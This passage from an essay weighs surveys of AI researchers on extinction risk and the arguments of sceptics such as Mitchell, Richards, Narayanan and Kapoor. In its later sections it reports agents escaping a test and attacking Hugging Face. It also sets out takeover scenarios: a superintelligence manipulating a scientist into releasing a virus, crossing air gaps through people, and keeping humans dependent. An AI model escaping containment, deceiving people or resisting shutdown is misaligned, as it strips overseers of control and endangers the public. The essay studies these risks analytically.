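Between 2022 and 2023, the year of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the researchers' expected date for HLMI moved 13 years closer. Bengio also came to expect it sooner that year and became far more worried, but the researchers as a group did not. Their answers to the direct question hardly changed, and on the older question the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

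### How the median doubled when the mean barely moved

The median risk estimate doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose by only about two points.

Suppose ten researchers give the answers 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The median is the middle of the list, which here is 5%. The mean is the total divided by ten, or 16.3%, and almost half of it comes from the researcher who said 80%. If she had said 20% instead, the mean would be 10.3% and the median would still be 5%. If she keeps her 80% but the two researchers who said 5% change their answers to 10%, the median doubles to 10% and the mean rises only to 17.3%.

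Something like this probably happened in the real survey. People tend to answer in round numbers, so many answers are 5% or 10%. In 2023, fewer than half of those who saw the general question gave 10% or more. In 2024, with all three versions of the question combined, 51% did. A modest shift was enough to move the median from one common answer to the next.

The median describes a typical researcher, while the mean, about 18%, is more useful to someone who has no view of her own and thinks every respondent equally likely to be right, since she would average their probabilities. Neither number shows how widely the researchers disagree. In Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the answers from December 2024 are at or below 1% and a quarter are at or above 25%. He concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". That is fair as a description of the probabilities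 but goes too far for the field as a whole, since 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety.

### 2042 or 2098?

The survey's largest framing effect is on dates. In the 2024 round, the researchers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about machines able to do every human occupation better and more cheaply than people, the even-chance date was 2098.

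The 56-year gap is hard to explain. A surgeon examines patients, decides whether to operate, cuts, stitches and explains the result to the family. If machines can do all of these tasks better and more cheaply, a hospital has little reason to hire a surgeon. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work where being human matters in itself, such as jury service. The dates should therefore be close together, but in the three earlier rounds they were more than 60 years apart.

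Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ, though they suggest several possibilities. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about such a job may well have led them to give later dates. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought about physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or ignored the instruction about feasibility.

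The form of the question also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents in 2023 estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing, and their combined answer was 17 years. The other half estimated the chance that it would exist after fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years, and their answers implied that reaching a 50% chance would take 34 years. AI Impacts weights the two groups equally because nobody knows which form is more accurate. Its later reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends combining the questions about tasks and occupations as well.

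Until now, people could accurately cite the same survey to show that experts expect human-level AI soon (2042) or much later (2098). These dates are a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive. They are better evidence that most researchers have no settled view, since a settled view would not change with the wording of the question.

Estimates of the probability of extinction may depend just as much on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others, in which college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower if they had first seen the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X".

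Grace responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that somebody who believes the risk is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. She also points out that the effect has appeared in only one study, and that nobody knows whether answers given after reading about lightning are more accurate. Her first point deals with rounding, but not with the possibility that people have no number in mind until they see the question. If so, the examples help to create an estimate rather than distort an existing one, and a blank box that invites a percentage would do the same.

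### Would the people who ignored the survey have answered differently?

The most common objection to the survey is that most people who received it did not reply. When Grace (2024) published *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on a forum, one reader suggested that researchers who weren't concerned about AI risk might never have opened the questionnaire.

With a response rate of 15%, a survey can show a majority view that most of the people invited don't hold. Suppose 100 researchers are invited, 15 reply, and eight of those, a majority, put the risk at 5% or more. If the other 85 would all have answered zero, only 8% of the whole group think the risk is that high.

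Grace has several replies in the FAQ. The invitation did not mention risk, so most recipients would not have known that extinction would come up. Very few people quit when it did, and about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Some groups were less likely to take part, but this does not obviously inflate the risk estimates. For example, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

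Grace's best evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had previously thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", as someone who works on existential risk probably would. She then looked only at those who chose "a little" or "very little". They had no obvious reason to take part out of concern about AI, and their median was also 5%. This makes it very unlikely that the 2023 result arose because worried researchers were more likely to reply.

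It doesn't rule out the opposite problem, that some researchers stay away because they disapprove of such surveys. In 2024 AI Impacts included a link where people could explain why they weren't taking part. Only 12 did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from the research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from other problems. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that such objections might explain about 10% of non-responses.

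Even that would not change the 2023 result much. Of every 100 people invited, 85 did not reply, and 10% of them is eight or nine people. If all of these would have answered zero and everyone else resembles the people who replied, the share of researchers giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome would fall from 58% to 53%, which is still a majority. If 30% of those who did not reply had stayed away for this reason, the share would fall to 43%, which is not a majority.

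The survey seems to be a fair sample of what researchers say when asked, but Grace's best evidence against bias also raises doubts about how much thought went into the answers. The description of "very little" thought included the example "I can't remember thinking about this". If people like that give the same median as everyone else, many of the answers may mean little more than "unlikely, but who knows?" Grace observes that respondents who have thought about the subject a lot give similar or somewhat higher numbers, so reflection does not seem to lower the estimate. But people who already fear AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, so this does not show that thinking would lead the others to the same answer.

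### The sponsor and the forecasters

Some critics suspect AI Impacts of producing results to please its funders. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of what she raises goes to respondents. She argues that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it. She also sent the 2022 invitation under several different affiliations and logos, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and saw no systematic difference in how many people replied.

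These are good answers to an accusation of corruption, but each team's convictions still shaped its questions. Grace acknowledges that AI Impacts has connections with the AI safety community, whose members think extinction is worth asking about. O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as forecasters, so they did not ask for a forecast. Readers can check this influence more easily than a motive, because AI Impacts publishes its full questionnaire and has kept almost all of the wording the same since 2016.

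The objection about forecasting is harder to answer, and Grace largely accepts it. Researchers who know how to train a neural network do not necessarily know what will happen to civilisation. The respondents' answers are so far apart that most of them must be badly wrong, and a group forecast that moves by 13 years in 14 months was probably poor before the change, after it, or both. Grace replies that people often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. The survey shows that this claim is false, even if none of the respondents can forecast well.

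It is also unclear what the respondents were forecasting. The question covers both extinction and a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and Grace says that many may have had the second in mind. She thinks that calling the result a "risk of extinction" could therefore mislead people. A reader of Hanania's newsletter suggested that some respondents may give a low probability because they expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous systems. Such forecasts would not be a reason to avoid regulation, because they depend on regulation happening.

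### What the UCL team counted

O'Donovan and colleagues avoided most of these problems by asking an open question rather than for a number, but their headline figure is too narrow to compare with AI Impacts' results. AI Impacts asked about extinction and disempowerment together, while the UCL team counted existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment separately. The three categories add up to 8.4%, or about one researcher in twelve. That total may be a little too high, because someone worried about control could be thinking of a delivery robot that runs people over.

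Grace is scathing about the UCL survey in her FAQ. She writes that the UCL team was not transparent about how it chose whom to invite, apparently discarded 20% of the completed questionnaires, and did not report any effort to reduce or measure the bias from people who didn't reply. She puts the survey's response rate at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, presumably because they count the invitations differently. Grace is criticising a rival, and her own response rate fell to 10% in the next round. But her complaint about transparency is reasonable, because readers can judge how well a sample represents a field only if they know how it was chosen.

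Even so, bias is unlikely to explain the gap between the two headlines. For the 8.4% to become a majority, the people who didn't answer the UCL survey would have to be far more worried than those who did.

### One hundred researchers who answer both surveys

Suppose 100 researchers answered both surveys as the real respondents did. On Portfolio's 2024 figures, 51 would give at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similar. On the UCL figures, eight would name existential risk, loss of control or disempowerment as their greatest worry. Even if all eight were among the 51, the other 43 would see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and worry more about something else.

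AI Impacts also asked respondents how much concern various developments deserved over the next 30 years. In 2024, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The figure for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals was lower, but still 46%. It is unsurprising that few researchers would choose badly chosen goals if they could name only one worry, so the two surveys agree on this point despite their opposite headlines.

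Still, if one of the 43 really believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everybody, the expected loss is about 800 million lives, and it is hard to see how fake videos could be worse. Some may be thinking of a disaster a century away, or of a disempowerment that leaves people alive. Others may worry most about what is already happening, or what they could do something about. And some may have typed 10% without believing it in any way that affects what they feel or do. Both surveys are compatible with all of these explanations, so there is little evidence for either the critics who say the 10% is not a real belief or the activists who say it is a cry of alarm.

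Their other answers suggest that many researchers take the risk seriously in a limited way. In the 2023 round, 54% called the alignment problem, as Stuart Russell describes it, very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. They also thought it likely that some AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only one of the 11 traits listed by Grace and colleagues that the median respondent thought less likely than not. The typical researcher agrees with Bengio that machines will do things their makers did not intend, but shares LeCun's doubt that they will try to take over.

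Most were also hopeful. In 2023, 68% thought HLMI was more likely to turn out well than badly, though almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. (In a Pew survey that Portfolio cites, 56% of American experts were hopeful, compared with 17% of the American public.) When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2024 what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% chose a faster pace and 34% chose a slower one.

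Another result helps explain why people laughed at David Krueger in Montreal. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far other people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Some of them must have been thinking about job losses or talking robots, since the question covered every kind of future risk. But it appears that a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 10% and still think that the people who talk about catastrophe misunderstand AI research. A student who met such a researcher at a conference would hear the scorn without learning how likely the researcher thought catastrophe was.

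### Have the events of 2026 changed researchers' minds?

Both large surveys date from 2024, so they can't show how researchers reacted to the incidents and resignations of 2026. The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, which ran from 1 to 9 October 2026, is more recent but much weaker evidence. According to Playtech, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

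That is well above the 34% who preferred a slower pace in AI Impacts' 2024 round. Researchers may have changed their minds after seeing agents break out of a test and attack a company. But AI Impacts asked which speed would make people feel most optimistic, not what developers should do. Chance may also explain part of the gap. Even in a random sample of 103 researchers, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way, and there is no good reason to think Cybernews picked its sample at random. Some respondents had contributed only to preprints, which are papers that no reviewer has checked. The poll also came out during heavy news coverage of AI risk, when people with strong opinions had good reason to take part. Nearly half of the respondents nevertheless expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good.

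The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely it was that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable and permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave the highest estimates, from 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said nobody knew enough to estimate it.

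Surveys that require a number tend to undercount that last group. AI Impacts removes answers that it can't read as numbers, so the few people who write "no idea" don't count towards the median. Many more probably feel the same way but enter a number such as 5% because the survey asks for one. Svenska Dagbladet's sample is too small to show how common such doubts are, and three colleagues from one university may have influenced each other.

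### Are leading researchers more worried than the rest?

The popular pattern holds only if leading researchers worry more than ordinary ones. The oldest direct evidence comes from 2012 and 2013, when Müller and Bostrom wrote to the 100 most-cited people in AI and several other groups. They urged recipients to reply even if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided", and warned that the results would reflect researchers' views only if nearly everybody took part. They also said the answers would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, whose subtitle included the word "dangers". Recipients could therefore guess much more about the purpose of the poll than AI Impacts' respondents could, which may have attracted some and put off others.

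The most-cited researchers appear to have been about as worried as other AI researchers. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts put a very similar question to ordinary researchers in 2016, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives their median answers as 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad". Together these also come to about 15%, though medians don't strictly add up, since different people may be in the middle each time.

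The later rounds don't show a large gap either. In 2023, the median estimate of the risk was at least 5% among researchers in both industry and universities, and those who had thought hard about the subject gave only somewhat higher numbers than those who had not. Samuel Marks's claim that more senior people at Anthropic are more worried remains untested, because too few staff from the frontier laboratories answer these surveys.

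Insiders' public estimates are less unusual than the headlines about them suggest. Neel Nanda puts the chance of human extinction at at least 10% and calls that an absurdly high number, according to SMARTmania. The median respondent in December 2024 also said 10%, though for a broader range of disasters. Geoffrey Irving, who compares humanity's chances to a coin toss, is more pessimistic than three-quarters of respondents, but many others in the survey gave similar estimates.

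The clearest difference is the time frame. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% applies to the next decade, whereas AI Impacts' general question has no end date, and its respondents did not expect a 50% chance of HLMI until 2042. Portfolio reports a similar gap in another project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, where the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. A university researcher and a laboratory manager could both say 10%, but the researcher may be thinking of her grandchildren's lifetime and the manager of his next few products, in which case only the manager would think the matter urgent.

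## Academics who doubt that intelligence is understood

Several academics have published their reasons for thinking the fear of extinction from AI is misplaced. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), came close to arguing that nobody needs to fear a superintelligent machine soon because nobody understands intelligence. People often reduce the sceptics' case to this inference, but other prominent sceptics rely more on facts about factories, offices and laboratories, and most of what they say would still hold if intelligence were understood.

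### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell blames four mistaken assumptions for experts' repeated overpromising about AI. Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, and several car companies promised self-driving cars by 2020. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, the field had such a bad name that people advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications.

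One disputed assumption is that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. People described the chess computer Deep Blue and the language model GPT-3 as such steps. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

People also wrongly assume that whatever is easy for them is easy for a machine. Computers mastered chess long before they could walk down a crowded pavement. The roboticist Hans Moravec attributed this to evolution, which has had a billion years to perfect perception and movement, while deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains, but charades, which children can play, was far beyond any AI when Mitchell wrote.

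The words used to describe programs can also mislead researchers. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers would name part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understood. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it understood. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop that Mitchell opened, gives a similar example. If people say that a program "reads" texts, they may come to believe that it does roughly what a human reader does. The names of tests can mislead in the same way. Machines have outscored people on tests of "reading comprehension" by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, which is known as shortcut learning.

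Finally, many researchers assume that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a big enough computer with the right software would have it. Mitchell cites psychologists and neuroscientists who think that even abstract ideas depend on having a body.

Mitchell argues that confident forecasts of human-level AI in the near future are unreliable, because people base them on intuitions about intelligence that make machines look closer to human ability than they are. She gives no date of her own, and she says researchers still disagree about whether larger networks and more data would be enough.

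Mitchell also concludes that two scenarios of dangerous AI rest on a false picture of intelligence. Nick Bostrom holds that any level of intelligence could go with any goal, so a superintelligence might use up the Earth to make paperclips. Stuart Russell imagines a machine that restores the climate by getting rid of people. Mitchell answers that human intelligence is bound up with emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a "pure rationality" that works without them.

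But a machine could understand what people want without caring about it, just as a good con man understands his victims. Mitchell's evidence also comes from humans, whose abilities evolved together, and she says only that it is "not at all clear" that the attributes can be separated. If they can't, a superintelligent machine would have desires and a strong sense of its own autonomy, so it would have more reason than Bostrom's paperclip maker to object when people tried to switch it off.

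### Richards and colleagues on what AI needs from people

Soon after the 2023 statement on extinction, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, explained why they disagreed with it. Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar are academics at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. They doubt that anyone can define superintelligence properly, but they assume for the sake of argument that somebody builds it. Their case then runs as follows:

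1. When one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting or overconsumption, or by changing the environment.
2. AI is not doing any of these. People supply its electricity and chips, it can't physically hunt anyone, and people control how much its data centres pollute.
3. A machine could manage without people only in a fully automated economy, from mines to chip factories. People would see each major step towards that economy and could intervene.
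4. Governments, researchers and the public can attend to only a few problems at once.
5. Extinction by a rogue AI is therefore extremely unlikely, and it should not be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

They accept that such an extinction is "not an impossibility" and that some people should study it, so they are much less dismissive than their title suggests.

Richards and colleagues' use of biology usefully corrects the lazy argument that cleverer species naturally exterminate stupider ones. About 370 million years ago, the spread of plants is thought to have altered the atmosphere enough to help kill three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues take this to show that superior intelligence is not what causes extinctions. The example also shows that a species can destroy others without competing with them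 for dominance or wishing them harm, which is much closer to what people who fear AI have in mind.

The claim about dependence is stronger, and it is largely true today. A machine that destroyed the people who run its power stations would soon stop working. But it would need only some people, and only until it had replacements for them. The argument also leaves out the other half of existential risk, a permanent loss of human control. A machine that depended on people could keep them alive and still control their future, as farmers do with dairy cows.

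The argument then depends on whether people would act at the checkpoints. They would have to recognise that a new robot factory mattered and give up the profits from it while their competitors carried on. The article does not explain why they would. A machine might also persuade people to build what it needed. Richards and colleagues recommend the kind of training and software that people already use against fraudulent emails. These would help against today's systems, but seem a weak defence against a machine better than humans at almost every cognitive task.

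These academics compare the fear of AI to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment outweighs any finite concern, however unlikely the punishment is. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would outrank every other problem. They are right to reject that reasoning, but a researcher who puts the risk at 5% or 10% doesn't need it, because a chance that large matters even if the loss is finite.

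They also point out that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids, because an impact is improbable. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how rare large ones are. Nobody has such data on superintelligence, so "extremely unlikely" is a judgement in the case of AI.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

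Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so they don't use the word to mean unimportant.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes four stages that people often confuse: inventing a method, such as the large language model; turning it into products; deciding to use them; and the spread of that use through society, which may require new habits, organisations and laws. The paper argues that AI changes the world mainly through use, and that the later stages are slow even when invention is fast. On this view, AI's effects will take decades, which gives people time to adapt and to keep control without drastic measures.

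Electricity is their main historical example. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely raised productivity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they also redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganised the work.

Their medical example shows what goes wrong when people hurry. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so it was in effect using the doctors' suspicions to make its predictions. Errors like this are hard to spot in advance, so hospitals and regulators have good reason to move slowly.

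Learning from experience is also harder in the physical world than in a game. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop, because a car can't safely learn by trial and error on the road.

Few people dispute that hospitals and factories change slowly, but it is less clear that the same delays apply to danger. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They said that their case about misuse rests instead on the claim that society can strengthen its defences against attackers. Strengthening defences is a sensible policy, but their concession means that the forty years it took to adopt electric motors are no evidence about how quickly AI could do harm.

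The July attack on Hugging Face is similarly awkward for these academics. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay attributes AI's risks mainly to deployment rather than development, but OpenAI's agents escaped from a test during development, and Hugging Face never chose to adopt them.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that expects rapid progress, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress faces speed limits, and that people can control such systems without first giving them the right goals. The two sides disagree about nearly everything that would follow once somebody built a very capable machine. Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they don't try to look beyond a world in which AI is far more advanced than today but people and organisations are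 still mostly in charge.

### Khlaaf and Xing ask how it would happen

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Scripps News asked in an article how software could actually kill 8.3 billion people. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could show them wrong, so that they don't resemble religious arguments. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, wanted a chain of physical evidence before anyone made policy.

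These academics argue that a claim should guide policy only if it sets out steps that somebody can check. The predictions of extinction mostly leave these steps out, and the steps that people do propose run into existing obstacles, so the predictions are not yet a sound basis for laws.

Xing compared making a virus to building a Lego model without instructions. The pieces don't assemble themselves, and the sequence and temperature have to be right. If a good design were enough, he said, developing drugs would be easy. Instructions for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but the weapons are rare because governments control the materials. Khlaaf made a similar point about nuclear weapons, whose control systems are "air-gapped", or physically disconnected from the internet. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to get in on a USB drive.

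Stuxnet did get in, though. An air gap forces an attacker to find a person who will carry something across it, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent machine could find one. He noted that many scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, and he could easily imagine a cleverer system tricking one of them into making and releasing a biological virus. That partly answers the question by explaining how software could act physically through a person, but the scientist would still face Xing's obstacles.

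Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, suggested that an AI might make its own life forms in an automated laboratory, or that self-replicating robots might turn on people. But he thinks these details don't matter, because a machine that had repeatedly improved itself would find methods that nobody can imagine. His argument has some merit, since a weak chess player can safely predict that a good computer will beat her even though she can't predict its moves. But she knows this from thousands of games in which computers beat people, and nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity. Soares could also give the same answer to any obstacle, which is what Khlaaf was complaining about.

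Some of the smaller claims behind the fear of human extinction are easier to test. Researchers can find out whether AI systems resist being switched off, whether they deceive the people who test them, and how much they help a beginner in a laboratory. The results can strengthen or weaken the case for danger long before any such disaster.

### What 76% of the AAAI's respondents doubted

The best-known statistic on the sceptical side comes from a report by the AAAI (2025) on the future of AI research. Its panel of 24 researchers included Rodney Brooks and Stuart Russell, who disagree about almost every aspect of AI's dangers. The association also surveyed its community and received 475 replies, 67% of them from people based mainly in universities. About a fifth of the respondents were students.

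According to TechSpot, 76% of the AI researchers surveyed thought it unlikely or very unlikely that adding more computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI. The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, but the question was about scaling up current AI approaches in general, not just language models.

The 76% may be a share of fewer than the full 475 respondents, because people chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 55% chose reasoning, and only 31% chose robots and other AI with bodies. The AAAI warned that the respondents on that last topic were self-selected.

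Respondents who expect scaling to fail may expect another method to succeed. In the reasoning questions, 62% of respondents thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from the older tradition of rules and logic. Someone with that view could still expect a combination of old and new methods to produce AGI in 2035. These results are compatible with the December 2024 round of AI Impacts' survey, in which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042.

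Respondents could doubt scaling and still worry about AI. According to TechSpot, Russell told New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling had not come with a comparable effort to understand the systems. He sees that lack of understanding as part of the danger.

### Does ignorance make the danger distant?

Anyone who concludes that we need not fear AI soon because we do not understand intelligence must assume that engineers can't build what they don't understand. That is nearly true for bridges and aircraft, but people can also make dangerous things without understanding how they work. Mitchell herself likens AI to alchemy, in which people mixed substances to see what would happen. Alchemists in China discovered gunpowder long before anybody could explain combustion.

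Deep learning has worked in much the same way. Engineers choose a network, a goal and a mass of data, and then find out what the trained system can do. The AAAI panel described the reasoning abilities of language models as surprising and as emerging automatically from large-scale training. The panel also wrote, in a chapter on safety that Russell helped to lead, that five years earlier most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding an AI system's behaviour with plain English sentences, such as one asking it to choose the reply that sounds most like what a wise and peaceful person might say.

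Uncertainty about how intelligence works is a reason to give more weight to early dates for human-level AI as well as late ones. A researcher might be sure that it will arrive between 2050 and 2070, with every year equally likely. If a colleague convinces her that nobody understands intelligence well enough to be so precise, she might widen her range to 2030 to 2090, still with every year equally likely. Her central date remains 2060, but the chance of arrival before 2040 has risen from zero to one in six, and so has the chance of arrival after 2080. If she worries mainly about being caught unprepared, she should now be more worried.

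A sceptic can answer that predictions about AI are more often too early than too late. Mitchell's four fallacies all make AI look closer than it is, and Simon and the carmakers all predicted success too soon. If so, the researcher should move her whole range later as well as widening it. That would have been good advice in 1960 and perhaps in 2016, but more recently progress has been faster than expected. Bengio had to bring his estimate forward by decades, and the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed brought theirs forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023.

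Our limited understanding of intelligence may delay AGI, but it also makes AGI harder to control once it arrives, because people who don't know why a system behaves well have little idea when it will stop. Nobody can say in advance whether the delay reduces the risk more than the difficulty of control increases it, so this ignorance is a weak reason for comfort.

The best sceptical reply is that none of this is evidence of danger. Narayanan and Kapoor make it in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would take the number seriously without asking how they got it. They recognise three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it.

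One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. But no machine has ever tried to take over the world, and the extinction of other animals is very little evidence of whether people can build a superintelligence or control it. Another way is to reason from a theory, as scientists do with asteroid impacts, but nobody has a theory of how technology and governments will develop. The remaining option is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

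Narayanan and Kapoor show why a forecaster's success on other questions is little reason to trust her estimates of rare disasters. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the exact probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. If the two forecast different events and are scored by a standard rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead. A few hundred good predictions about elections therefore can't show whether someone's 1% estimate for human extinction should be one in a million.

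This is a strong objection to treating Hinton's 10%, or anyone else's figure, as a measurement. Instrumental convergence explains why a capable system might seek control, and Soares's examples of laboratories and robots show how everyone might die, but nobody can calculate a probability from either.

The objection applies equally to low estimates. By this standard, nobody has justified a figure of one in a million, and Richards and colleagues have not justified "extremely unlikely", which is also a probability, though not a numerical one. A government that decides to leave AI alone is also relying on a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor partly recognise this, since they concede that it may be too late by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk. They answer that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.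 This argument concerns what governments may do, so a researcher can accept it and still worry about the risk.

### What has happened since the sceptics wrote

François Chollet, an AI researcher, has spent years designing tests that machines can't pass by memorising answers. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. In March 2026 the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. On 3 September the foundation scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7%, running it with the standard software it uses to compare all models. With software that included features designed by OpenAI, Astra reached 99.9%.

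This score counts against the view that current AI can only repeat what it has seen, and that a test of unfamiliar problems would hold it back for many years. It also counts somewhat against the spirit of Mitchell's paper, which stressed how badly deep learning copes with new situations. But it doesn't refute her warning about names. A test with "AGI" in its title is a clear example of what McDermott complained about, and the foundation itself says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The score also doesn't settle the question that 76% of the AAAI's respondents answered, because it alone can't show how much of the improvement came from scaling and how much from new methods.

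Mitchell's claim that the things people do without thinking are the hardest for machines has so far held up for physical tasks but not for conversation. She listed carrying on a conversation among these things in 2021, and ChatGPT appeared the following year. But she also mentioned housekeeping robots, and Scripps News reported in September 2026 that Elon Musk had repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling a humanoid robot to consumers. This record partly supports Richards and colleagues, who thought that robotics would fall behind software and that machines would continue to need people.

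The ARC-AGI-3 result has little bearing on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which they said would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. They had already warned against reading too much into tests. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but answering exam questions is a small part of a lawyer's work.

The economic evidence supports the sceptics better. A study they cite found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson wrote that, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and pay were rising even for radiologists, whose work once seemed easy to automate. He quoted Chollet, who said that AI could not yet do a single job from 2022 end to end. Chollet, whose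 own tests AI was about to beat so quickly, saw no contradiction between high scores and people keeping their jobs.

These figures are evidence against the prediction that AI would quickly put office workers out of work, but much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. Anyone who expects a sudden change when AI begins to improve itself would also have expected an ordinary economy in 2026. And if the effects of a normal technology take 40 years to appear, three quiet years are a weak test of the theory that AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers who had adopted their view after the disappointing release of GPT-5 that they might not have understood it. That was honest, but it makes the theory hard to prove wrong.

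Parts of the essay are more open to challenge. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan described the gap between what AI agents can do and what they can do reliably as a major barrier to useful agents. A year later, writing with colleagues, they criticised Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt ran to thousands of lines, and Google had not released the code. But they also said that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. The essay also makes the kind of falsifiable predictions that Khlaaf asked for, including some about how well AI can forecast events and persuade people. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that events have refuted those predictions or soon will.

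### What no benchmark can settle

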